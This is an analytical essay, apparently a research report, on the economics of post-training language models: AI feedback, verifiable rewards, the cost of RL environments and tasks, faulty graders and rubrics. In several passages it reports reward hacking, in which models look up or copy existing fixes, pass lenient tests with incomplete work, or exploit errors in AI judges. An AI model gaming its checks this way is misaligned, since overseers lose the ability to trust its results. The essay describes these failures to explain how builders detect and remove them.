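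Douglas raises cost when discussing feedback on the intermediate steps of a task. A university can pay doctoral students to mark undergraduates' work, he says, but nobody could afford that for everything a model has to learn. A developer therefore chooses between spending money on people's time and spending it on computing. If it has a reliable reward for the final result, it can let the model keep trying until something works. His argument is about the price of human labour, but it concerns guidance far more detailed than preference labels.

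Patel loosely recalled a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning, compared with hundreds of millions on the base model. Douglas replied that it is better to get the algorithm right before committing to a large run. On his account, companies could have paid for much more reinforcement learning earlier, but they were still working out how to do it.

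Lambert, who also worked on Tülu 3, gives cost a larger role in his 2026 textbook, but he is writing about AI feedback and about research groups with far less money than Anthropic.

### Who moved first

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The best-known academic work on AI feedback, including AlpacaFarm, followed in 2023, and by then Google was studying it too. This order suggests that the price of labels did not drive the change to AI feedback, because groups with little money should then have led it.

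The rich companies replaced only some of their human labels. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept human labels for helpfulness. In OpenAI's case, Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on human rankings. Each company turned to AI for a task where people had followed instructions badly or the instructions kept changing.

Groups with less money replaced far more of their human labelling. Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, trained the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 334,302 preference pairs labelled by AI models. Human labels for those pairs would have cost about $334,000 at $1 each, compared with about $3,300 for AI labels at a cent each. The higher figure is well within the range that Lambert says open groups could not afford, so a group in that position might be able to do preference training on this scale only with AI labels.

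AI feedback had attractions besides price. The Tülu 3 researchers took prompts from existing preference datasets, including two with human labels, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, then generated new responses and had GPT-4o judge them. Models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals, whose labels were free to download. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the responses were also new and often came from stronger models.

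Price had a clearer influence on the choice of AI judge. Lambert and colleagues compared five models as judges, and the systems trained on each model's labels had similar average scores, from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o's labels gave the highest score, by only 0.1 points, but they say they chose it because it was easy to use, cheap and fast.

The order is harder to establish for verifiable rewards. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that academic researchers had used them for mathematics before Tülu 3. But the result that other developers set out to match came from OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the field. *DeepSeek-R1* credits OpenAI's o1 as the first model to improve by reasoning at greater length, and says no other approach had matched its general reasoning. Lambert and colleagues describe their recipe as drawing on "partial details from proprietary methods", so the open groups were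 at least partly following companies that could afford human labels.

A group that mainly wanted to save money would have done better to copy a stronger model than to run large-scale training with verifiable rewards, provided that someone else had already paid to train the stronger model. DeepSeek tried both methods on a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Qwen family, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. After more than 10,000 steps of training with verifiable rewards, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1's training pipeline, a method called distillation, the model solved 72.6%. DeepSeek calls distillation "both economical and effective" and warns that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning may need enormous computing power and still do worse.

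The order of adoption is therefore evidence against cost being the reason the leading companies switched to either AI feedback or verifiable rewards. It is much more consistent with cost being a reason AI feedback spread so widely among everyone else.

### How far to trust the reasons

Complaints about the price of annotation are a convention in this field. They give a paper a practical problem to solve, and few reviewers will object to them. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, for example, the developers write that their earlier work depended heavily on supervised data, which are "time-intensive to gather". One of the two papers they cite there is *Math-Shepherd*, whose purpose was to replace human step labels with automatic ones. Both *Math-Shepherd* and R1-Zero still needed problems with known answers.

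Explanations can also improve after a method succeeds. The introduction to that first version presents R1-Zero as an attempt to see how far a model could get without supervised data. The argument that human traces introduce bias and cap performance appears in the introduction to a later revision, written after R1 had become famous. DeepSeek's developers may well have believed this all along, but a planning document from 2024 would be stronger evidence of why they chose the method than the revision is. Douglas was also speaking in hindsight, about a method he said had "finally worked".

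Most of the relevant decisions have left no public explanation at all. Lambert and colleagues checked a popular public ranking of chatbots in November 2024 and found that none of the top 50 models had released its post-training data. OpenAI has never published a full recipe for o1. What companies do publish is a selection, and commercial interests may affect it. A company may prefer to describe a change as a scientific advance rather than a way to cut its bills, and may not want competitors to know how much it pays for data. (Scale AI, which sells human data, was a sponsor of the episode in which Douglas spoke, though he argued there that companies spend much more on computing than on people.)

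Lambert and colleagues argued for verifiable rewards on the basis of their results and simplicity, without claiming that they save money on labels. This omission is more informative than a complaint about annotation costs at the start of a paper on AI feedback, because such complaints are so common. Lambert and colleagues could easily have mentioned savings, since they worked for a non-profit, had considered prices when choosing an AI judge, and would not have had the claim questioned.

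## Why mathematics and code came first

The subjects developers chose to train on are evidence of their motives, independent of the reasons they gave. If they adopted verifiable rewards mainly to avoid paying for expert judgment, medicine and law should have been early targets, because doctors and lawyers charge so much. If they chose subjects where a way to check answers already existed, they should have started with those that have published answers. If they wanted revenue, code should have taken priority over mathematics, since companies pay for working software and hardly anybody pays for solutions to olympiad problems.

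### What developers trained on

Lambert and colleagues picked the subjects for Tülu 3 by how easily a program could check them. They settled on mathematics and instructions with testable constraints, and left more complex checks, such as running code, for later. Coding was one of the skills they wanted the model to have, so they did not leave it out for lack of interest. (Their three sets of prompts also matched three of the benchmarks they used to measure the model. That suggests a motive unrelated to labels, which is that developers train on what they will be scored on.)

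DeepSeek's choice for R1 was broader. *DeepSeek-R1* lists these questions:

| Subject | Questions | What they are | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, up to international olympiads | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes | Programming-contest problems, and real issues from GitHub | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, mostly chemistry and biology | Match with the correct option |
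| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web and computer-generated puzzles | Automatic check |
| General requests | 66,000, plus 12,000 on harmlessness | Creative writing, editing, factual questions, role-play | Reward models |

(The list may be incomplete for R1-Zero. Its 10,400 steps of 32 questions made 1.6 passes through its training data, which implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number of checkable ones here.)

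Medicine appears only in the science set, where 7.3% of the questions cover "other topics such as health and medicine". That is at most about 1,600 medical questions. DeepSeek lists no law questions.

Mathematics remained prominent in the training of later open models. A year after Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI trained *Olmo 3* (2025) on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, instruction-following, general chat and, by then, coding. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 260,000 prompts for each of two versions of a model from JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. Mathematics was the largest category in both, with 23% of the prompts in one and 28% in the other. JetBrains would presumably have made code the largest category if revenue had determined the mix. But it assembled most of its prompts from public releases, so the proportions partly reflect what other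 groups had already made available.

### Answers that somebody else had paid for

Most of these questions came with an answer because people had needed one for some other purpose. A competition can't award medals without agreed solutions, and contestants complain when a solution is wrong. Programmers write tests to protect their own software. DeepSeek's bug-fixing tasks each combine a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of tests that fail until someone repairs it. (GSM8K is an exception. OpenAI paid people to write its school problems for work on language models, and released them in 2021.)

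Sometimes a developer had to create its own tests for checking answers. For the worked examples used to train R1 before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests. It had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It then ran contestants' correct submissions to find and discard invalid tests, and used their incorrect submissions to select tests that expose errors.

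None of that labour appears in a training budget. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a newly commissioned task. At $200 each, R1's 26,000 mathematics questions would have cost $5.2 million, compared with the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for computing. The true figure would be lower, since mathematics problems are simpler to write than most tasks in that price range. Developers can also reuse the same archive. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on the same competition problems as its smaller predecessor.

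Because developers inherited these answers for free, the cost explanation is harder to test. A developer would compare the price of human judgment with the price of its replacement, which is cheap only when somebody else has already written the answer key. Without existing answers, preference labels could easily be cheaper, because writing 66,000 answers at even $10 each would cost $660,000. The near-absence of medicine and law therefore counts against the simple claim that developers replaced the most expensive judgments first, but not against the claim that they used free answers where they found them.

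Medicine and law also have answer keys, since their licensing exams contain multiple-choice questions, a format DeepSeek used for chemistry. But such questions make a poor reward. A model that guesses blindly among four options will be right in about 4 of 16 attempts, and each lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real solution would in that group. If the guesses follow a cue, such as choosing the longest option, training can strengthen the model's reliance on it.

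Other developers have noticed problems with multiple-choice questions. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models that reason about images, describes making such questions open-ended to reduce reward hacking. JetBrains limited how many it used because too many could make Mellum2 worse at following instructions. An exam also tests only part of what a doctor does. Hospitals record enormous numbers of real decisions, but the records are private, and a recorded diagnosis may be one doctor's unconfirmed opinion.

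### From contest problems to office work

In published training reports, developers started with subjects that had ready-made answers, then added tasks for which they had to build the check. The first two models in the table come from different organisations and the other three from Nvidia, so the dates show when each subject appeared in these reports, not when anyone first trained on it.

| Date | Model | Subjects that the earlier rows do not list |
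|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | School and competition mathematics, checkable instructions |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Contest programming, bug fixes, multiple-choice science, logic puzzles |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 | Search, general tool use, long documents |
| April 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | Formal proofs, work in a computer terminal, resistance to attempts to bypass safety training |
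| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Office and productivity workflows |

The last three rows draw on *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). By April 2026 Nvidia was training on 21 environments and 37 datasets. It does not list medicine or law among the subjects, although its science questions may include some medical ones.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed, who worked at start-ups that build RL environments and at AI companies old and new, also remember mathematics and code coming first. "Coding and in some sense math kickstarted all the RL environments explorations," one researcher told them, adding that tasks in these two subjects are still the most plentiful. Mathematics had a practical advantage because most problems need only a question and an answer, with no environment.

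More recently, one interviewee thought that "math might be shrinking". Demand for coding tasks remains strong, and the tasks have become more like a programmer's job, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as tests to pass. The main growth is in enterprise workflows such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making pivot tables. A founder said AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and enterprise workflows are both. Founders who sell these environments have a reason to predict a boom in them, but Nvidia's list shifted the same way.

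Revenue seems to have influenced the later choices more than the first ones. Mathematics came early although it earns little, while office work had to wait until companies were willing to build copies of the software it uses. The price of labels is a poor explanation for the later move to office work. An ordinary office worker can check an expense report in a few minutes, so developers looking for expensive judgments to replace would be unlikely to choose this kind of work.

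### Whether the training carries over

A developer might train a model on mathematics to improve its performance in other subjects. If mathematical training also improved answers about medicine, developers could make progress in medicine while giving little attention to medical questions, and the order in which they trained on subjects would be weaker evidence of their motives.

There is some evidence that skills learned in one subject carry over to others. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model of 7 billion parameters to use code while solving mathematics problems. The model also improved on questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy, apparently because it had learned habits of tool use that do not depend on the subject. Skills can carry over even between subjects that seem unrelated. In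 *REASONING GYM* (2025), which trains models on computer-generated puzzles, a model trained on games did poorly at the games themselves but improved by 21.8% on algebra.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four kinds of task: mathematics, code, database queries and general questions. It calculates a guaranteed minimum score for a model trained on one kind and tested on another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum for all three other kinds, by as much as 25.9 points for general questions. Training on the other kinds did little to raise the minimum for mathematics, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points.

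However, other studies found that the benefit varies by subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science improved with training on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. The researchers think this is because pretraining covers the first group much better, so the model already has knowledge that any reinforcement learning can bring out. Even in mathematics and code, scores rose much less on harder tests than on easier ones.

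Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematical training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. Training on code helped an assistant model in most other subjects, but it made a pretrained model's formatting so rigid that its answers in other subjects were hard to extract. Nvidia's developers saw severe losses on other benchmarks when they trained on a single environment, and steady gains when they trained on all their environments together.

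One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well as others. This may not contradict the finding that mathematics transfers best, because the studies mostly test small models on self-contained questions, while the founder's customers want agents that can work through several applications in a row. Pretraining data contains plenty of physics and philosophy but presumably very few records of people using accounting software, so models may have much less knowledge of such work for mathematical training to bring out.

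Reasoning practice did little to improve answers to the general requests for which developers had used so many preference labels. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores before and after the model's first stage of reinforcement learning, which focused on reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On the two tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval rose from 50.1% to 55.8% and Arena-Hard fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

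### Where the three explanations come apart

Developers would have started with mathematics and code whether they cared most about cost, capability or scalability, because people judge long proofs and programs slowly and often wrongly, while a checker with an answer key is cheap, accurate and fast. Subjects with only some of these advantages are more useful for working out which one mattered most.

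Judging a proof takes a trained mathematician, so it is one of the more expensive judgments in mathematics and a natural one to automate to save money. DeepSeek still excluded proofs, because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. As late as September 2026, Pistis was using a language model to remove proof-style questions from its training data. Nvidia did train on proofs, but only formal ones, which a program can verify. These developers waited for a reliable check, even though an automatic one might have saved them money. This favours capability or scalability over cost as the explanation, but doesn't show which of the two is right.

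Software engineering had both tests and commercial value, yet DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on it. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the time each evaluation took, which made training inefficient. Nvidia later trained on software engineering in a separate stage, because attempts at these tasks were so slow that they would have held up training on everything else. An accurate check also had to be fast enough to keep pace with training. This looks like the scalability problem with human labels, although the checks here were automated.

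*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to separating capability from scalability. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, and changed both the prompts and the source of the reward:

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8 | 41.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
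| Half mathematics with a checker, half chat with a reward model | 81.0 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, with a reward model for both | 78.6 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

The first two score columns are for mathematics tests and the last two are for open-ended requests. On the same mathematics prompts, the checker beat the reward model by only 1.0 and 2.5 points. If checkers were better only because their rewards are more accurate, one might expect a larger gap. The scalability explanation predicts a small advantage in a small run, because a reward model causes most trouble when training goes on long enough for the model being trained to exploit the reward model's errors. One experiment on a small model can't establish that explanation, and a reward model trained on different data might have done worse.

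The lower rows show why preference rewards remained in use. Replacing half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts raised AlpacaEval scores by 17 points or more and did not clearly reduce mathematics performance. A developer who wants a good conversational assistant has to train it on conversation, most of which no program can check.

Companies that wanted to drop learned rewards altogether therefore couldn't. Pistis uses automatic checks where a task allows them, because models learn to exploit AI judges, but it still uses a judge for search and for questions about long documents. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun used programs to check code, logic and instruction following, and a preference-trained reward model for tasks without a verifier.

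General chat was also where developers had bought preference labels in bulk, so replacing them there offered the largest total saving. Many developers did switch to AI judges for chat, as the cost explanation predicts, but Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, kept human preferences. It trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* on public preference data and some newly collected human labels. Nvidia had used such a reward model more sparingly for the smaller model before it. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, it used one throughout the training on checkable tasks, and then added a final stage of RLHF alone.

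## What it costs to build checkable tasks

An automatic check costs very little to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek can keep more than 2,500 live containers, each an isolated copy of a software environment, on a single machine. But someone has to create the check first. Office work has no ready-made answer keys like those for competition mathematics, so developers have to build or buy tasks, and a single task often costs as much as several hundred preference labels.

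### One task taken apart

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about Chinese data companies, gives the example of a manager who leaves his assistant a one-line request to arrange a trip to Shanghai the following week so he can see someone.

That line is the prompt, and it is the cheap part. The environment has to supply a mock company's email, calendar and booking system, with clues in them about whom the manager wants to see and when both people are free. When the model sends an email, the mock system has to change as a real one would. It also has to return to its starting state before the next attempt, and attempts that run at the same time must not mix their data. (Some suppliers fill these systems with the records of failed businesses. One supplier, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak.)

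An expert then works out a reference solution, which proves that the task is possible and gives the grader something to compare with. The grader has to check more than the obvious signs of success, because an email marked "sent" may have gone to the wrong person or lack its attachment.

Next, the builder measures the task's difficulty by letting a model try it many times. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, has a 28% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. If every attempt fails, the task may be hard or impossible, and one founder would want a second person to solve it without help before trusting the task. A developer might also discard a task as too easy once the model passes it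 about 70% of the time.

The trial attempts also expose reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the fix online, or find it in a later version of the code that the builder left in the project's history. The builder removes that shortcut, runs the attempts again and often finds another. Barber and Denain quote a founder who says that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

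People do most of this work, apart from attempting the tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that software engineers build the environments, while doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what should earn a reward. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding these experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality, and a researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the work.

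### Prices

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. An especially complex software-engineering task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. Huxiu reports that suppliers base their quotes on what an expert normally earns for similar work and how long the task takes. At $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 would buy two to twenty hours of an expert's time.

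Copies of websites and applications are a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel put a simple website copy at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. At 300 tasks per copy, the website copy adds about $67 per task and the Slack copy adds $1,000. Many cheap copies are buggy websites that an AI model wrote and nobody checked properly.

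Exclusive access to a task or environment costs a developer four to five times as much as sharing it with other customers. This makes the quoted ranges hard to compare, because a $2,000 task might be an expensive shared one or a cheap exclusive one.

Prices in China look similar. Huxiu reports ¥1,000 to ¥3,000 (roughly $140 to $420) for a record of a user's behaviour in an application, and about ¥10,000 ($1,400) for a record of a complete piece of work. These records are raw material for building tasks, not finished tasks. Buyers there have also become more demanding and now calculate the return on their purchases, test how much each dataset contributes, and drop suppliers whose data is messy.

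### The cost per attempt

As with preference labels, the price of a task matters less than how many attempts share it:

cost per attempt = task price / (attempts per run × runs) + computing per attempt

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that a developer uses a task for 64 attempts in each of five training runs. A task bought for $1,000 then costs $3.13 per attempt. The paper also assumes that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the public price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time. Computing adds $7.50 per attempt, which brings the total to $10.63.

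In a run as long as R1-Zero's, one set of ordinary preference labels would have cost less than a cent per attempt. Even buying new labels at $10 each every 400 steps would have cost only $3.20 per attempt, about the same as the $1,000 task. A developer that pays such prices for tasks is therefore probably not trying to save money on labels. Labelling would cost much more if people had to read everything the model writes, because at $0.11 per 50 words, half a million tokens would cost about $825 to read. But a labeller could usually judge the finished work without reading all of that.

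Erdil and colleagues use their figures to argue that developers should pay more for tasks. At $480 of computing per run, a task uses $2,400 of computing over five runs, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if the cheaper version teaches the model less. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from tasks that programs generate or low-paid contractors write. The three work at Mechanize, which sells the kind of task they recommend.

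The argument depends heavily on how long the attempts are:

| Length of an attempt | Computing per attempt | Computing over 320 attempts | A $1,000 task's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens, the average on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified | $0.30 | $96 | 91% |
| 100,000 tokens, Mechanize's figure for leading tasks in August 2025 | $1.50 | $480 | 68% |
| 500,000 tokens, its projection for a year later | $7.50 | $2,400 | 29% |

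If each attempt uses 20,000 tokens, a $1,000 task costs ten times as much as the computing it uses, so a developer would do better to look for a cheaper task. Erdil and colleagues accepted this reasoning and recommended spending about $500 per task for the 100,000-token attempts of 2025.

Erdil and colleagues' other assumptions are open to question too. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports sampling 16 attempts per question. With groups of 16, the computing cost over five runs falls from $2,400 to $600, while the task's cost per attempt rises to $12.50. They also use the price xAI charged customers, $15 per million tokens. If running the chips cost a third of that, the $2,400 would be $800. They defend the full price as an opportunity cost, since xAI could have sold the same computing, but that holds only if enough customers wanted it.

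Spending on tasks and computing also need not rise in proportion just because the two complement each other. How much to spend on tasks depends on how much each extra dollar improves them, and spending more does not reliably produce a sound grader.

### Faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to get a grader right. It is a set of 500 software problems from public Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept those that seemed sound. If each review took an hour at $100, the reviews alone would have cost about $510,000, or roughly $1,000 per problem in the final set.

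Many of the surviving problems were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

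OpenAI recommended that people use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

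OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed, and broken problems are more common among those. Suppose 100 tasks in a set of 1,000 are impossible, and a model solves 90% of the other 900. It fails 190 tasks, and more than half of those are impossible, compared with a tenth of the whole set. The audit's 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Neither 59.4% nor even 30% should be taken as the share of training tasks that are broken.

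Developers select training tasks in a similar way, though. They want tasks that the model usually fails, so they are also likely to collect broken ones. Many coding tasks for training come from the same kind of source as these benchmarks. A programmer who writes tests for one change to a project has no reason to allow for every other way of making that change. The audits are much weaker evidence about a task that a specialist wrote from scratch for $2,000.

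A fault also has different effects in training and in a benchmark. If a test is so strict that every attempt fails, a benchmark understates the model's ability, whereas in training the test only wastes compute. Lenient tests do more damage in training, because the model learns to pass them with incomplete work. Reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro audit disagreed most about lenient tests, which were the most common label among the human engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and among the agents for 4.1%.

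The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, warns that a careless automatic check can approve a training environment in which the intended tests never run. A program that checks only whether a command finished without an error won't detect this. The developers also delete each project's history so that a model can't copy the original fix.

### Rubrics for work without exact answers

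Much professional work has no reference answer for a program to match, so developers grade it with rubrics. The usual template is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, roughly ten per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a judge decides whether the answer meets it, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

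*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) turned the same format into a reward for reinforcement learning. One of its questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Of the rubric's seven criteria, two are essential (using the formula and recommending the safe dose) and three are important (explaining why the first dose is partial, showing the calculation and using the patient's data correctly). One is optional, and the last covers the pitfall of ignoring the risk of overcorrection.

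In one version of the method, an AI judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The weights in this rubric add up to 5.3. Now take an answer that applies the formula, shows the calculation and uses the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 units at once. It meets one essential and two important criteria, so it scores 2.4 / 5.3, or 0.45. Almost half marks is generous for advice that could harm the patient. In a group of even worse answers, it would receive a positive advantage.

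In the other version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall, and it needs one judgment per attempt instead of one per criterion. With 16 attempts per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, that means 16 judgments per question instead of an average of 120.

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others. All three rubric rows use the single rating:

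| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

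An AI model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as the human ones if it had a good answer to work from. Without one, the score fell by 3.9 points, and the rubric was barely better than having the judge compare each attempt with the reference directly. Expertise was still necessary, but an expert could supply it by writing an answer, which is presumably quicker than writing ten weighted criteria. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells human data, so finding that AI-written rubrics are good enough does not serve the company's commercial interest.

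GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training and also graded the final test, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well with that judge. In a separate experiment that partly addresses this concern, training with science rubrics raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's plain ratings.

Other researchers have had worse results with AI-written rubrics. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) finds that a rubric generated from the question alone can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Even a good rubric doesn't make the judge reliable. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report that reordering the options or moving the instructions can change an AI judge's scores by as much as the improvements that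 papers claim. They recommend a programmed check wherever one exists.

Rubrics can also supplement a programmed check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that penalises bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. In other work it describes, training with verifiable rewards for questions with exact answers and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than training with either reward alone. Researchers began with broad principles, as in Constitutional AI, then wrote criteria for each task, and now increasingly update the criteria as the model's outputs change during training, according to *EvoRS* (2026). These updates should stop the criteria from going out of date as preference labels do.

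Experts still do much of this work for commercial training data. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to automate the process. Huxiu reports that some tasks now have 40 or 50 criteria, a few have more than 100, and the price rises with the number of criteria.

### Tasks built by AI models

According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, so developers who need this many have good reason to automate creating them.

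The simplest approach is to convert existing software changes into tasks. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects and kept those that had solved a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. A program ran the tests before and after the original fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, all the failing tests had to pass after it, and every test that had passed before had to keep passing. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original changes.

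Installing the software that a project's tests need is a common obstacle. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that test suites often failed because other software was missing, and that AI agents were given the job of installing it because doing so by hand was slow. *GLM-5* (2026) also describes having a language model write the code that reads each project's test results. SWE-smith avoids the shortage of suitable code changes by having a model insert bugs into working code, keeping only those that make an existing test fail.

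For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek used agents to build and check tasks. One agent decides whether a project can run in a container and designs a task, and another sets up the environment and tests. Several more attempt the task. An inspection agent then reads their attempts and looks for errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and opportunities for reward hacking. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes back for inspection. DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks, using their difficulty and correctness as the reward.

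*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better data and environments rather than new algorithms. It also says the model's ability to construct tasks "remains far from perfect". People still supply much of the raw material for these tasks, many of which start from coding sessions and complaints that DeepSeek's employees and partners sent in.

Published costs for AI-built tasks are low, but they depend on what the researchers count. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can keep track of what others know, reports a cost of $0.74 to generate one task. The pipeline makes about 13 attempts for each task it keeps, so an accepted task costs $9.70. That is a twentieth of the lowest price Barber and Denain heard.

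*CrossEnv* (2026) reports an even lower figure. Its 100 environments yield 51,566 candidate tasks at an average of about 4,000 tokens each, or six cents per candidate at $15 per million tokens. This covers only building the environments, not writing the tasks or deciding which to accept. The researchers also tested the graders on samples from 100 finished tasks. The reference solutions all received full marks. Solutions lost marks for leaving out a required step, but not for doing harmless steps in a different order.

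These costs allow a rough test of Mechanize's warning about cheap tasks. If broken tasks waste all the computing spent on them, then

cost per sound task = (task price + computing) / share of tasks that are sound

Suppose AI-built tasks cost $10 each and 30% are broken, while expert-built tasks cost $1,000 each and 5% are broken. Both fault rates are guesses, the first taken from SWE-bench Pro. With Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task, each working task costs about $3,440 if built by AI and $3,580 if built by experts, counting the money spent on broken ones. With $480 of computing per task, those costs fall to about $700 and $1,560. Expert-built tasks are cheaper per working task only when computing exceeds about $2,760 per task.

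That result can reverse for the longest attempts. If each AI-built task also needs 64 trial attempts at $7.50, and the expert's price already includes them, a sound AI-built task costs about $4,130, more than an expert-built one. The calculation also counts only the money wasted on broken tasks, but training with a lenient grader can teach the model to cheat. For short attempts, a developer could spend several hundred dollars per task on finding such graders and still save money.

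## Spending on human work after the change

Developers spent more on human work after AI feedback and automatic checks spread. The three best-known sellers of human data, Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, took in roughly $2.1 billion in 2024 and $2.8 billion in 2025, and Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. This rise contradicts the simplest version of the cost explanation, which predicts that spending would fall. Cost could still explain the shift, because a method that makes each unit of training cheaper can raise the total bill.

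### What the vendors earned

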